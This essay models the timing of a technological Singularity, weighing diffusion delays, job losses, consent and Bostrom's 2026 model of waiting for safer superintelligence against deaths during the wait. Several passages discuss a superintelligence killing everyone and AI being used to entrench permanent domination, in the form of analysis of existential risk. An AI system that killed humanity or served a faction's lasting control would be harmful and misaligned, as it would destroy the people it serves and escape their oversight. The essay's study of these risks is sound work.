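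Greater-than-human intelligence might spread quickly even though today's AI is being adopted slowly. Companies now have to reorganise work around tools that make mistakes and need supervision, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the reorganising itself. But it would still need people's permission and trust.

Poor countries might wait longest. Amodei compares income per person of about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa with $75,000 in the United States. He is optimistic about getting new medicines to poor countries quickly, but less confident about economic growth, because corruption and weak institutions limit what intelligence can achieve. Some people will also refuse treatments they distrust. A sceptic can add that many of the diseases that kill poor people can already be cured, but the patients can't pay for treatment. More discoveries wouldn't solve that problem, although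 much cheaper treatments might.

### When an earlier discovery brings an earlier benefit

A delay between discovery and use doesn't necessarily make an earlier discovery less valuable. Suppose researchers discover a cure in year D. Testing and production can begin only then and take L years. Hospitals also need staff and equipment, which will be ready in year R whether or not the discovery comes early. Patients get the cure when both are complete, in year

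T = max(D + L, R).

The table assumes that testing and production take eight years.

| Hospitals ready | Cure arrives if discovered in year 20 | Cure arrives if discovered in year 19 | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 25 | Year 28 | Year 27 | 1 year |
| Year 27.5 | Year 28 | Year 27.5 | 6 months |
| Year 30 | Year 30 | Year 30 | None |

In the first row, patients wait eight years after the discovery but still gain the full year. In the last row, the cure goes unused for longer, and making the discovery sooner helps nobody.

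If overall quality of life climbs from 1 to 100 over the ten years after the Singularity, instead of jumping, bringing the Singularity forward a year still gains 99. But the gain falls to 66 if a third of the improvement depends on things that will be ready on a fixed date after the climb, regardless of when the Singularity happens.

If a bottleneck ends on a date that doesn't depend on when the Singularity happens, the equal quality assumption is strictly false, because life in the first years after an earlier Singularity would be worse than in the first years after a later one. The assumption holds only if everything people wait for after the Singularity would come earlier by the same amount as the Singularity itself.

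This may be roughly true, because AI could work on the bottlenecks too. In the last row, suppose a superintelligence could train staff and plan buildings so well that hospitals were ready six years after the discovery. The cure would then arrive in year 28, or in year 27 if the discovery came a year earlier, which restores the full year's gain. Amodei expects something like this, with obstacles limiting what AI can do at first but AI increasingly finding ways around them. The bottlenecks most likely to stay on a fixed schedule are those that depend on human agreement, such as a treaty that governments will renegotiate in a particular year.

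The model also shows that hastening the discovery is only one way to help. If a government cut testing and production from eight years to seven, patients in the first row would gain as much as if the discovery came a year sooner. Patients in the last row would benefit only from work on the hospitals. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents researchers from testing drugs in computer simulations, and how to redesign the regulators. Progress on either question would help patients whenever the Singularity came.

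Faster distribution could save even more lives. Suppose a treatment that prevents nearly all deaths reaches another tenth of the world's population each year for ten years. At today's 63 million deaths a year, about 315 million people would die during the rollout. Starting a year earlier would prevent about 63 million deaths. Finishing in five years instead of ten would get the treatment to people two and a half years sooner on average, preventing about 158 million deaths, as many as hastening the Singularity by two and a half years.

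### Lost jobs and time to adapt

Speed can do harm even if the Singularity goes well, most obviously by putting people out of work. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023, against 319,000 additional jobs building data centres, though those jobs end when the buildings are complete. A Census Bureau survey found that 18 per cent of US firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, but only 2 per cent reported cutting jobs because of it, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*.

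The losses are concentrated in a few groups. Employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations is about 19 per cent lower, according to a Stanford finding cited in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026). Goldman finds that people who lose their jobs spend about five weeks longer looking for work, and that those aged 35 and over are worst affected (Lichtenberg, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

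Goldman now thinks AI could displace one worker in 11. Companies have tended to wait for recessions to lay off workers whom automation can replace, so many of these workers might lose their jobs at once (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A Singularity could displace far more. Amodei expects that AI will eventually do nearly everything so well and cheaply that the present economic system will no longer make sense. He finds it harder to say how people will then support themselves than what will give their lives meaning.

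Delay mostly postpones these job losses. If people work for 40 years, about one worker in 40 retires during a year's delay and never loses a job to AI. But about as many young people start work in that year, and they lose their jobs instead. The delay therefore doesn't reduce the number of people who suffer unless people use the time to prepare. Students could avoid training for professions that are about to disappear, and governments could decide how to support people who have no wages.

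The running example shows how much preparation could matter. Suppose upheaval makes life worth only 0.5 a year for two years after the Singularity, before it rises to 100. The default total is then 97,821. If the Singularity comes a year sooner and the upheaval still lasts two years, the total is 97,920, so the gain is still 99. But if people are less prepared and the upheaval lasts three years, the total is 97,820.5, slightly below the default. People then reach the good years on the same date as in the default, but spend one more year in upheaval.

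How much a year of preparation matters depends partly on how much time people have. Moving the Singularity from 20 years away to 19 removes 5 per cent of the time to prepare, while moving it from two years away to one removes half. The value of the year also depends on what people can learn in advance. Amodei thinks any new economic system would need a lot of experimentation. Governments can try out income payments before the Singularity, but they can't observe an economy in which AI does nearly everything until one exists.

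Starting the transition later also doesn't make it slower. If the same transition began in 2041 instead of 2040, people would have just as much change to absorb each year. Amodei thinks a century of progress in 5 to 10 years is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb "without extreme turbulence". Anyone who objects mainly to the pace should want a longer transition, which could mean starting sooner and moving more slowly.

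### Public choice and the present world

Even if the Singularity is inevitable, people can choose who will own the most capable systems, how to share the income and who gets new treatments first. If it comes before the public has considered these questions, a few companies and officials may decide them by default. A year's delay has about a one in four chance of including a US presidential election, in which most of the world can't vote. For a delay of six weeks, like the one at Anthropic, the chance is about one in 35.

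A delay gives the public a choice only if someone consults them during it. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can give people valuable time to shape a technology's effects, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. If governments spend an extra year arguing about whether to allow AI and decide nothing about how to share its benefits, the public gains no control.

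Some people would value being asked even if they would have chosen the same thing. A family that comes home to find a neighbour has moved all their belongings into a better house may like the house and still object. The area under the curve doesn't include this objection unless it makes people's lives worse. A delay removes the objection if the public gets a real vote during it, but not if the same change is simply imposed a year later. A hasty decision could also be impossible to reverse, which would change the quality of the whole future, not only its start.

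People may also miss parts of the present world, such as their profession, the work of human artists, or a way of life in which people need one another's labour. Amodei answers that hunter-gatherers might have thought life would be meaningless without hunting, and that most people enjoy doing things even though they are far from the best in the world at them. These points are a good reason to expect later generations to be content, but they are less comforting to someone who has spent 30 years mastering a craft and wanted to practise it for another ten.

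A year's delay gives that person one more year of the craft before it loses its place in the economy anyway. The running example already counts that year in the 1 that is lost when the Singularity comes a year earlier. Someone who loves the present world might value a year of it at 60 instead of 1, and then hastening the Singularity by a year gains 40 instead of 99. Hastening would be a loss only for someone who valued a year of the present above 100, and that person would not agree that life after the Singularity is better.

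A short delay can spare some people a loss that it would only postpone for others. A craftsman about to retire could finish his career in the world he trained for, and the last speakers of a dying language could finish recording it while only they can. A year is worth much more to them than to someone starting a career, who would lose the rest of it either way.

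## What changes when the date affects how well it goes

So far, we have assumed that a Singularity in year 19 is as safe as one in year 20. Suppose that reaching it a year sooner means skipping some safety work, which adds a 1 per cent chance that the Singularity kills everyone on the day it happens. The earlier date then has an expected total of 19 + 0.99 × 98,100 = 97,138, compared with 98,020 for a safe Singularity in year 20. Arriving a year sooner now lowers the total by 882, whereas it raised the total by 99 when there was no added risk.

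The earlier date is better only if it adds less than about 1 in 1,000 to the risk (99 ÷ 98,100).

### A little risk against a lot of time

The acceptable risk is even smaller if the future is longer. If humanity lasts a million years, hastening the Singularity by a year still gains 99 units of value, but a catastrophe loses nearly 100 million. In Ord's framework, a year's advancement is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of survival, because the advancement adds one year at the final level while survival preserves all million.

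In 2003 Bostrom made the same comparison on a cosmic scale and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 per cent of one billion years is 10 million. The figure is cautious, because if each year's delay puts one in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach, losing 1 per cent of them takes about 50 million years. Bostrom advised standard utilitarians to make safety their first, second, third and fourth priority.

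The ratio is much lower if the future is short. If humanity were going to last only 100 years after the Singularity, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify about one year of delay.

The comparison also assumes that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. A superintelligence that killed everyone might build a civilisation whose members had lives worth living, and someone who counts all conscious beings equally would have to include them. But if that civilisation were even 1 per cent less valuable than ours would have been, avoiding a percentage point of risk would still be worth about 100,000 years of delay. Someone who expects it to be just as good has no such reason to wait, and the choice then depends on the people alive now, whom the catastrophe would still kill.

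None of this shows that waiting makes the Singularity safer. On the impersonal view, another year of research is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by even one part in a million. If the research achieves nothing, or if waiting increases the risk, the delay only does harm.

### Better values instead of an earlier start

The date could also affect how good life is after a Singularity that everyone survives. Ord suggests that humanity's values might become locked in at some stage of development, so that improving them beforehand could leave people with better values for millions of years.

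Suppose the future lasts 1,000 years, and each year is worth 1 before the Singularity and 100 after it. Suppose also that the institutions in place when superintelligence arrives last until the end, and that one more year of preparation makes life under them 0.1 per cent better. A Singularity in year 20 then gives 20 years at 1 and 980 years at 100.1, for a total of 98,118. A Singularity in year 19, without the extra preparation, gives a total of 98,119. A lasting improvement of a thousandth is therefore worth about as much as a year's head start. In a million-year future, an improvement of a millionth would be enough to make up for the delay.

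The year of preparation is worthwhile only if the improvement lasts. If the better institutions made a difference for 50 years and then everyone ended up with the same ones anyway, that year would gain 5 units and lose 99.

Superintelligence could give whoever controls it enough power to prevent any later change in how society is run. In the discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, one commenter feared that powerful people would align AI to themselves and use it to dominate everyone else forever. A year spent dividing that power more widely could be worth far more than getting superintelligence a year sooner. But a year's delay could also let a dictatorship catch up with its rivals, so the benefit of waiting is less clear for institutions than for safety researchers, who would get more time to work.

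### Dangers of waiting

So far, assuming that the Singularity is inevitable has ruled out anything destroying the world before it happens. Without that assumption, every year of waiting carries some risk of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that a superintelligence might have prevented. Bostrom thinks AI systems just short of superintelligence could add to the danger by making biological weapons easier to produce or raising the stakes between rival countries.

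In the years around 2000, Yudkowsky argued for speed because he saw a danger of this kind, nanotechnological war, and believed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. If waiting is dangerous and superintelligence is safe by nature, there is no reason to wait. Yudkowsky now says he was an accelerationist in those years, until he recognized that alignment "didn't come free".

A simple model shows why that one change was enough. Bostrom summarises it from a 2021 post by Binder, who considers only humanity's chance of surviving. Let m be the yearly risk of extinction while we wait, and P(t) the risk that a superintelligence launched at time t destroys humanity. The chance of getting through both dangers is

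e^(−mt) × (1 − P(t)).

Waiting improves the overall chance of success as long as the probability of a successful launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly risk that the world destroys itself first. For example, if a launch has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding today and an 82 per cent chance next year, waiting is better unless the world has more than about a 2.4 per cent chance of destroying itself in the meantime.

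Suppose the AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity's best chance is to wait 29 years, until the AI risk is just under 1 per cent. With a background risk of 1 per cent a year, it should wait only eight years and accept an AI risk of 8.7 per cent.

If the AI risk starts at 95 per cent, which is closer to Yudkowsky's later view, it would be best to wait six years, even with a background risk of about 10 per cent a year. Yudkowsky would therefore have had to give up the case for haste even if he had stayed just as worried about nanotechnology.

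The background danger may depend on how fast technology advances. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that we may be in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would shorten this period, which could improve humanity's long-term chances even if it raised near-term risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later argument for faster development rests partly on the same point.

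If a dangerous stage lasts a century and carries a 0.5 per cent risk each year, humanity has a 61 per cent chance of surviving it. Getting through it in 50 years at the same yearly risk raises the chance to 78 per cent. But if going twice as fast doubles the yearly risk, the chance falls back to 61 per cent.

Moving faster reduces dangers that grow the longer people live with a technology, such as accidental nuclear war, but not dangers that come from taking a new step, such as building a superintelligence. The time-of-perils argument therefore supports an earlier Singularity only if superintelligence would end the other dangers and hurrying would not make its launch much riskier.

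### Bostrom's model with AI risk

Bostrom's 2026 model applies the same trade-off to people already alive. Like the version without AI risk described earlier, it assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If the only choice were between launching today and never launching, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40. If superintelligence extended remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

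The choice changes when people can wait for safer AI. Let p0 be the risk of a launch today, and suppose safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r, so that the risk at time t is p0 × e^(−rt). A reduction of 10 per cent a year makes r about 0.105. Expected remaining life is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) / m1,

where m0 is the death rate before the launch (1/40) and m1 the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The only change from the earlier formula is the factor for the chance that the launch goes well. Bostrom finds that life expectancy is highest with a wait of

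t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, falling by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about eight months.

The wait is short because the gains and losses from waiting nearly cancel. When the risk is 20 per cent, research lowers it by about 2.1 percentage points a year, which adds 29.5 years to each person's expected life. But 2.5 per cent of people die each year and lose an 80 per cent chance of 1,400 more years, an average loss of 28 years across the whole population. People also live through one more ordinary year before the launch. Each year of waiting therefore adds only 2.5 years of expected life per person at first, and the gain disappears when the risk falls to 18.6 per cent.

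Faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. For an initial risk of 20 per cent, Bostrom finds it best to launch at once if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, to wait 2.6 years if it falls by 50 per cent, and to wait less than ten months if it falls by 99 per cent. Very slow research lowers the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait, and very fast research soon removes most of the risk. The longest waits come from high initial risks that fall slowly. A reader who recoded the model found that Bostrom's table gives the wrong wait for a 95 per cent risk falling by 1 per cent a year, which should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.

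In a fuller version, life after the launch is twice as good, people discount the future at 3 per cent a year, and each additional year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before. If research again cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 1.1 years when the risk starts at 20 per cent and 8.4 years when it starts at 50 per cent. In both cases the launch still has roughly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

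### Which death rate to use

The eight-month wait depends on a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, more than three times the observed rate of 0.77 per cent. With the observed rate, the formula gives a best wait of about eleven years and a risk at launch of 6.2 per cent instead of 18.6 per cent.

The table compares these results with those for someone who cares only about humanity's survival and puts the background risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent a year. AI risk falls by 10 per cent a year throughout.

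| Initial AI risk | Wait at Bostrom's death rate | Wait at the observed death rate | Wait if only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 24 years | 42 years |
| Risk at which to launch | 18.6% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

All three columns come from nearly the same calculation. People waiting for a safer launch face a yearly risk of losing everything, and the larger that risk is, the more danger they should accept from launching earlier. For individuals, the yearly risk is that of their own death. Humanity's yearly risk of extinction is much smaller, so a launch can be worth the danger for everyone alive even when it isn't for humanity.

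Neither constant death rate is right, because the risk of dying rises with age. No constant rate fits both the number of people who die today and the number of years people have left.

Whether to wait another year depends on how many of the surviving people will die in that year. If 0.9 per cent of them were dying each year a decade from now, the best wait with an initial risk of 20 per cent would be between nine and ten years, much closer to eleven years than to eight months. With higher initial risks, the wait is longer and more of today's people grow old during it, so the answer moves further towards Bostrom's.

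The model's other inputs are harder to correct because nobody has measured the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone, or how quickly research reduces that chance.

### Fast to the capability, then a pause

Safety research may also progress faster at some times than at others. Bostrom separates the period before anyone can build a superintelligence from any pause between having one ready and deploying it. In the first period, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. During the pause, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the pause, followed by slower progress as the easier problems run out.

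In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and then 5 per cent a year. A 20 per cent risk would fall to about 14 per cent in less than four months, and to 10.5 per cent a year later. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5 per cent.

Suppose superintelligence is five years away by default, and the risk would fall by only 5 per cent a year until then. If people could choose both when to reach the capability and when to launch, the best plan in the model, starting from a 20 per cent risk, would be to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come 3.7 years earlier than by default.

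A pause would also allow testing. In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A more dangerous system is more likely to fail, so the tests can identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures. Bostrom adds that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

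The advice to hurry and then pause depends on a windfall whose size Bostrom chose for illustration, and on the pause actually happening. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, but he says current leads are only a few months. A developer could hurry and then find a competitor too close behind to allow a pause of 1.3 years. Hurrying would then have reduced the time for safety research without gaining anything in return.

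Government pauses could last longer, but Bostrom lists many ways they could go wrong. A pause could come too early and make people unwilling to accept a useful one later. It could exempt the military and so push research towards weapons, or move the work to less cooperative countries. An international ban could become permanent, and it would need strong enforcement, which might itself become totalitarian. These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are. A commenter replied that most of them describe failed pauses, and that a properly enforced pause would also stop the hardware and software progress that could cause a sudden jump afterwards.

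Another commenter argued that the model could never lead to a launch, because if it gives a three-year wait today, it will give another three-year wait next year, when a slightly different population is alive. In the basic model, however, the remaining wait next year will be two years, because the AI risk will have fallen. But Bostrom recognises a similar problem if the people in charge are always too young and healthy to be in a hurry, since each new group may have its own reasons for delay.

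### Objections to the gamble

Haggstrom objects most strongly to Bostrom leaving out future generations. Bostrom can always say that the conclusions follow from the person-affecting view and aren't his own, which Haggstrom calls a "deniability clause". Haggstrom holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the analysis that includes them for later. On LessWrong, a commenter called the view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions and noted that earlier generations who followed it would have risked humanity's survival for a tiny chance of immortality.

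Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct, all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, like one party in a "moral parliament", and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also pointed out that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, or even to people in other countries.

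But the best wait is much longer if people care even modestly about future generations. One reader reran the model with people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a 20 per cent risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years, even at Bostrom's high death rate. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from 18.6 per cent to about 6 per cent. In 2003, Bostrom reckoned that a reduction of 12 percentage points was worth more than 120 million years of delay, and here it requires only about ten more years. A moral parliament with even a few members who care about future generations should wait much longer than eight months.

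How much people care about the distant future is disputed. A commenter who thinks they care little cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Many people may still care enough to accept a ten-year wait.

The reader who reran the model also noticed that the model gives the same average life expectancy for a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as for a plan that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and lets the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to advance, even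 if the numbers are the same. The reply is fair, but it means that a figure such as 97 per cent can't by itself justify a launch.

The model also treats death as the worst outcome. Several commenters worried about futures in which people can't escape permanent servitude or cruelty. If such a life were as bad as a successful Singularity is good, a 5 per cent chance of it would be as bad as a 10 per cent chance of death, and the best wait would usually be longer.

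**Consent.** Unlike a patient who chooses a risky operation, whoever launches a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who gain little from an early launch. If the AI risk is falling by 10 per cent a year, someone with an even chance of dying this year should want to launch at any AI risk below about 87 per cent. For someone with a 5 per cent chance of dying, the limit is about 32 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old whose death rate would be no lower after launch does better to wait as long as the AI risk is still falling, so no launch date suits all three.

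Haggstrom wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require everyone to agree, which would amount to a ban. In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that one can analyse a choice without deciding who should make it, and that the patient in the surgery example presumably has the final say. He expects the real decision probably won't come from a fully legitimate process, so he asks what different people should push for. His reply answers the charge that the analysis assumes a planner who overrules everyone, but it gives no reason to go ahead without consent.

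**Other ways to save the dying.** Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the only options are gambling on superintelligence now and never having it. They compare the gamble to jumping off a cliff to escape an uncomfortable altitude when there are other ways down the mountain. They add that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

Replying to commenters, Bostrom agreed that progress in ordinary medicine or brain preservation would also make a later launch better for existing people, because they would lose less by waiting. He thinks there is a decent chance that current preservation methods work, but hardly anyone uses them. Treatments for ageing would be easier to spread, though progress so far has been slow. If AI short of superintelligence could speed up their development, he sees that as another reason for any pause to come as late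 as possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom mostly about the size of the risk. If the risk starts at 99 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's basic model already gives a wait of 35.5 years. If it starts at 99 per cent and there is no safety progress, it is best never to launch. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore oppose haste without giving any weight to future generations.

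### Who wants what pace, and why

People who favour speed differ in how much their arguments depend on the risk being low. One commenter who welcomed Bostrom's paper wants AI development to accelerate, mainly for the sake of the billions of people alive today. The commenter argues that a pause would gravely harm them by delaying medicine that could save their lives. The commenter rejects any theory in which huge numbers of possible people make the living count for almost nothing, but admits that the case for acceleration "depends in large part on the risk being low".

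Krier argues against a pause because of the economic growth it would prevent. This argument has the same limit, since a year's growth can outweigh the benefits of a pause only if the pause would remove very little risk.

Bostrom's case for moving quickly relies on counting only existing people, on superintelligence extending their lives enormously, and on many of them dying soon without it, so it can hold even if the risk is not low. In the version of the paper on his website, he says it "becomes clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the LessWrong version, he says only that this "becomes plausible", which is easier to defend when both the risk and the pace of safety research are unknown. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

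Haggstrom counts Amodei as an accelerationist because he describes many serious dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* and still insists on pushing ahead. Someone can consistently believe both if they think others would build the technology anyway, and that a careful company should therefore stay in front. This argument assumes that the Singularity is nearly inevitable, not that it is safe. Amodei has since delayed Anthropic's next large training run by at least six weeks, so he evidently thinks a leading company can give up some time.

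Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, though they hope humanity will eventually build a safe one. Haggstrom's demand for consent would apply even if the risk were much lower. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, which falls between a ban and a short pause. That delay is about as long as the waits the model gives at realistic death rates when the initial risk is 20 per cent or a little higher.

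Many of these positions would converge if the risk were low, but perhaps not all. Suppose everyone agreed that a launch today had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that research would cut this chance by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's model, existing people would do best to launch at once, even at the observed death rate. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would still need to estimate the background risk of extinction, because they would wait seven months if it were 0.1 per cent a year but 22 years if it were 0.01 per cent.
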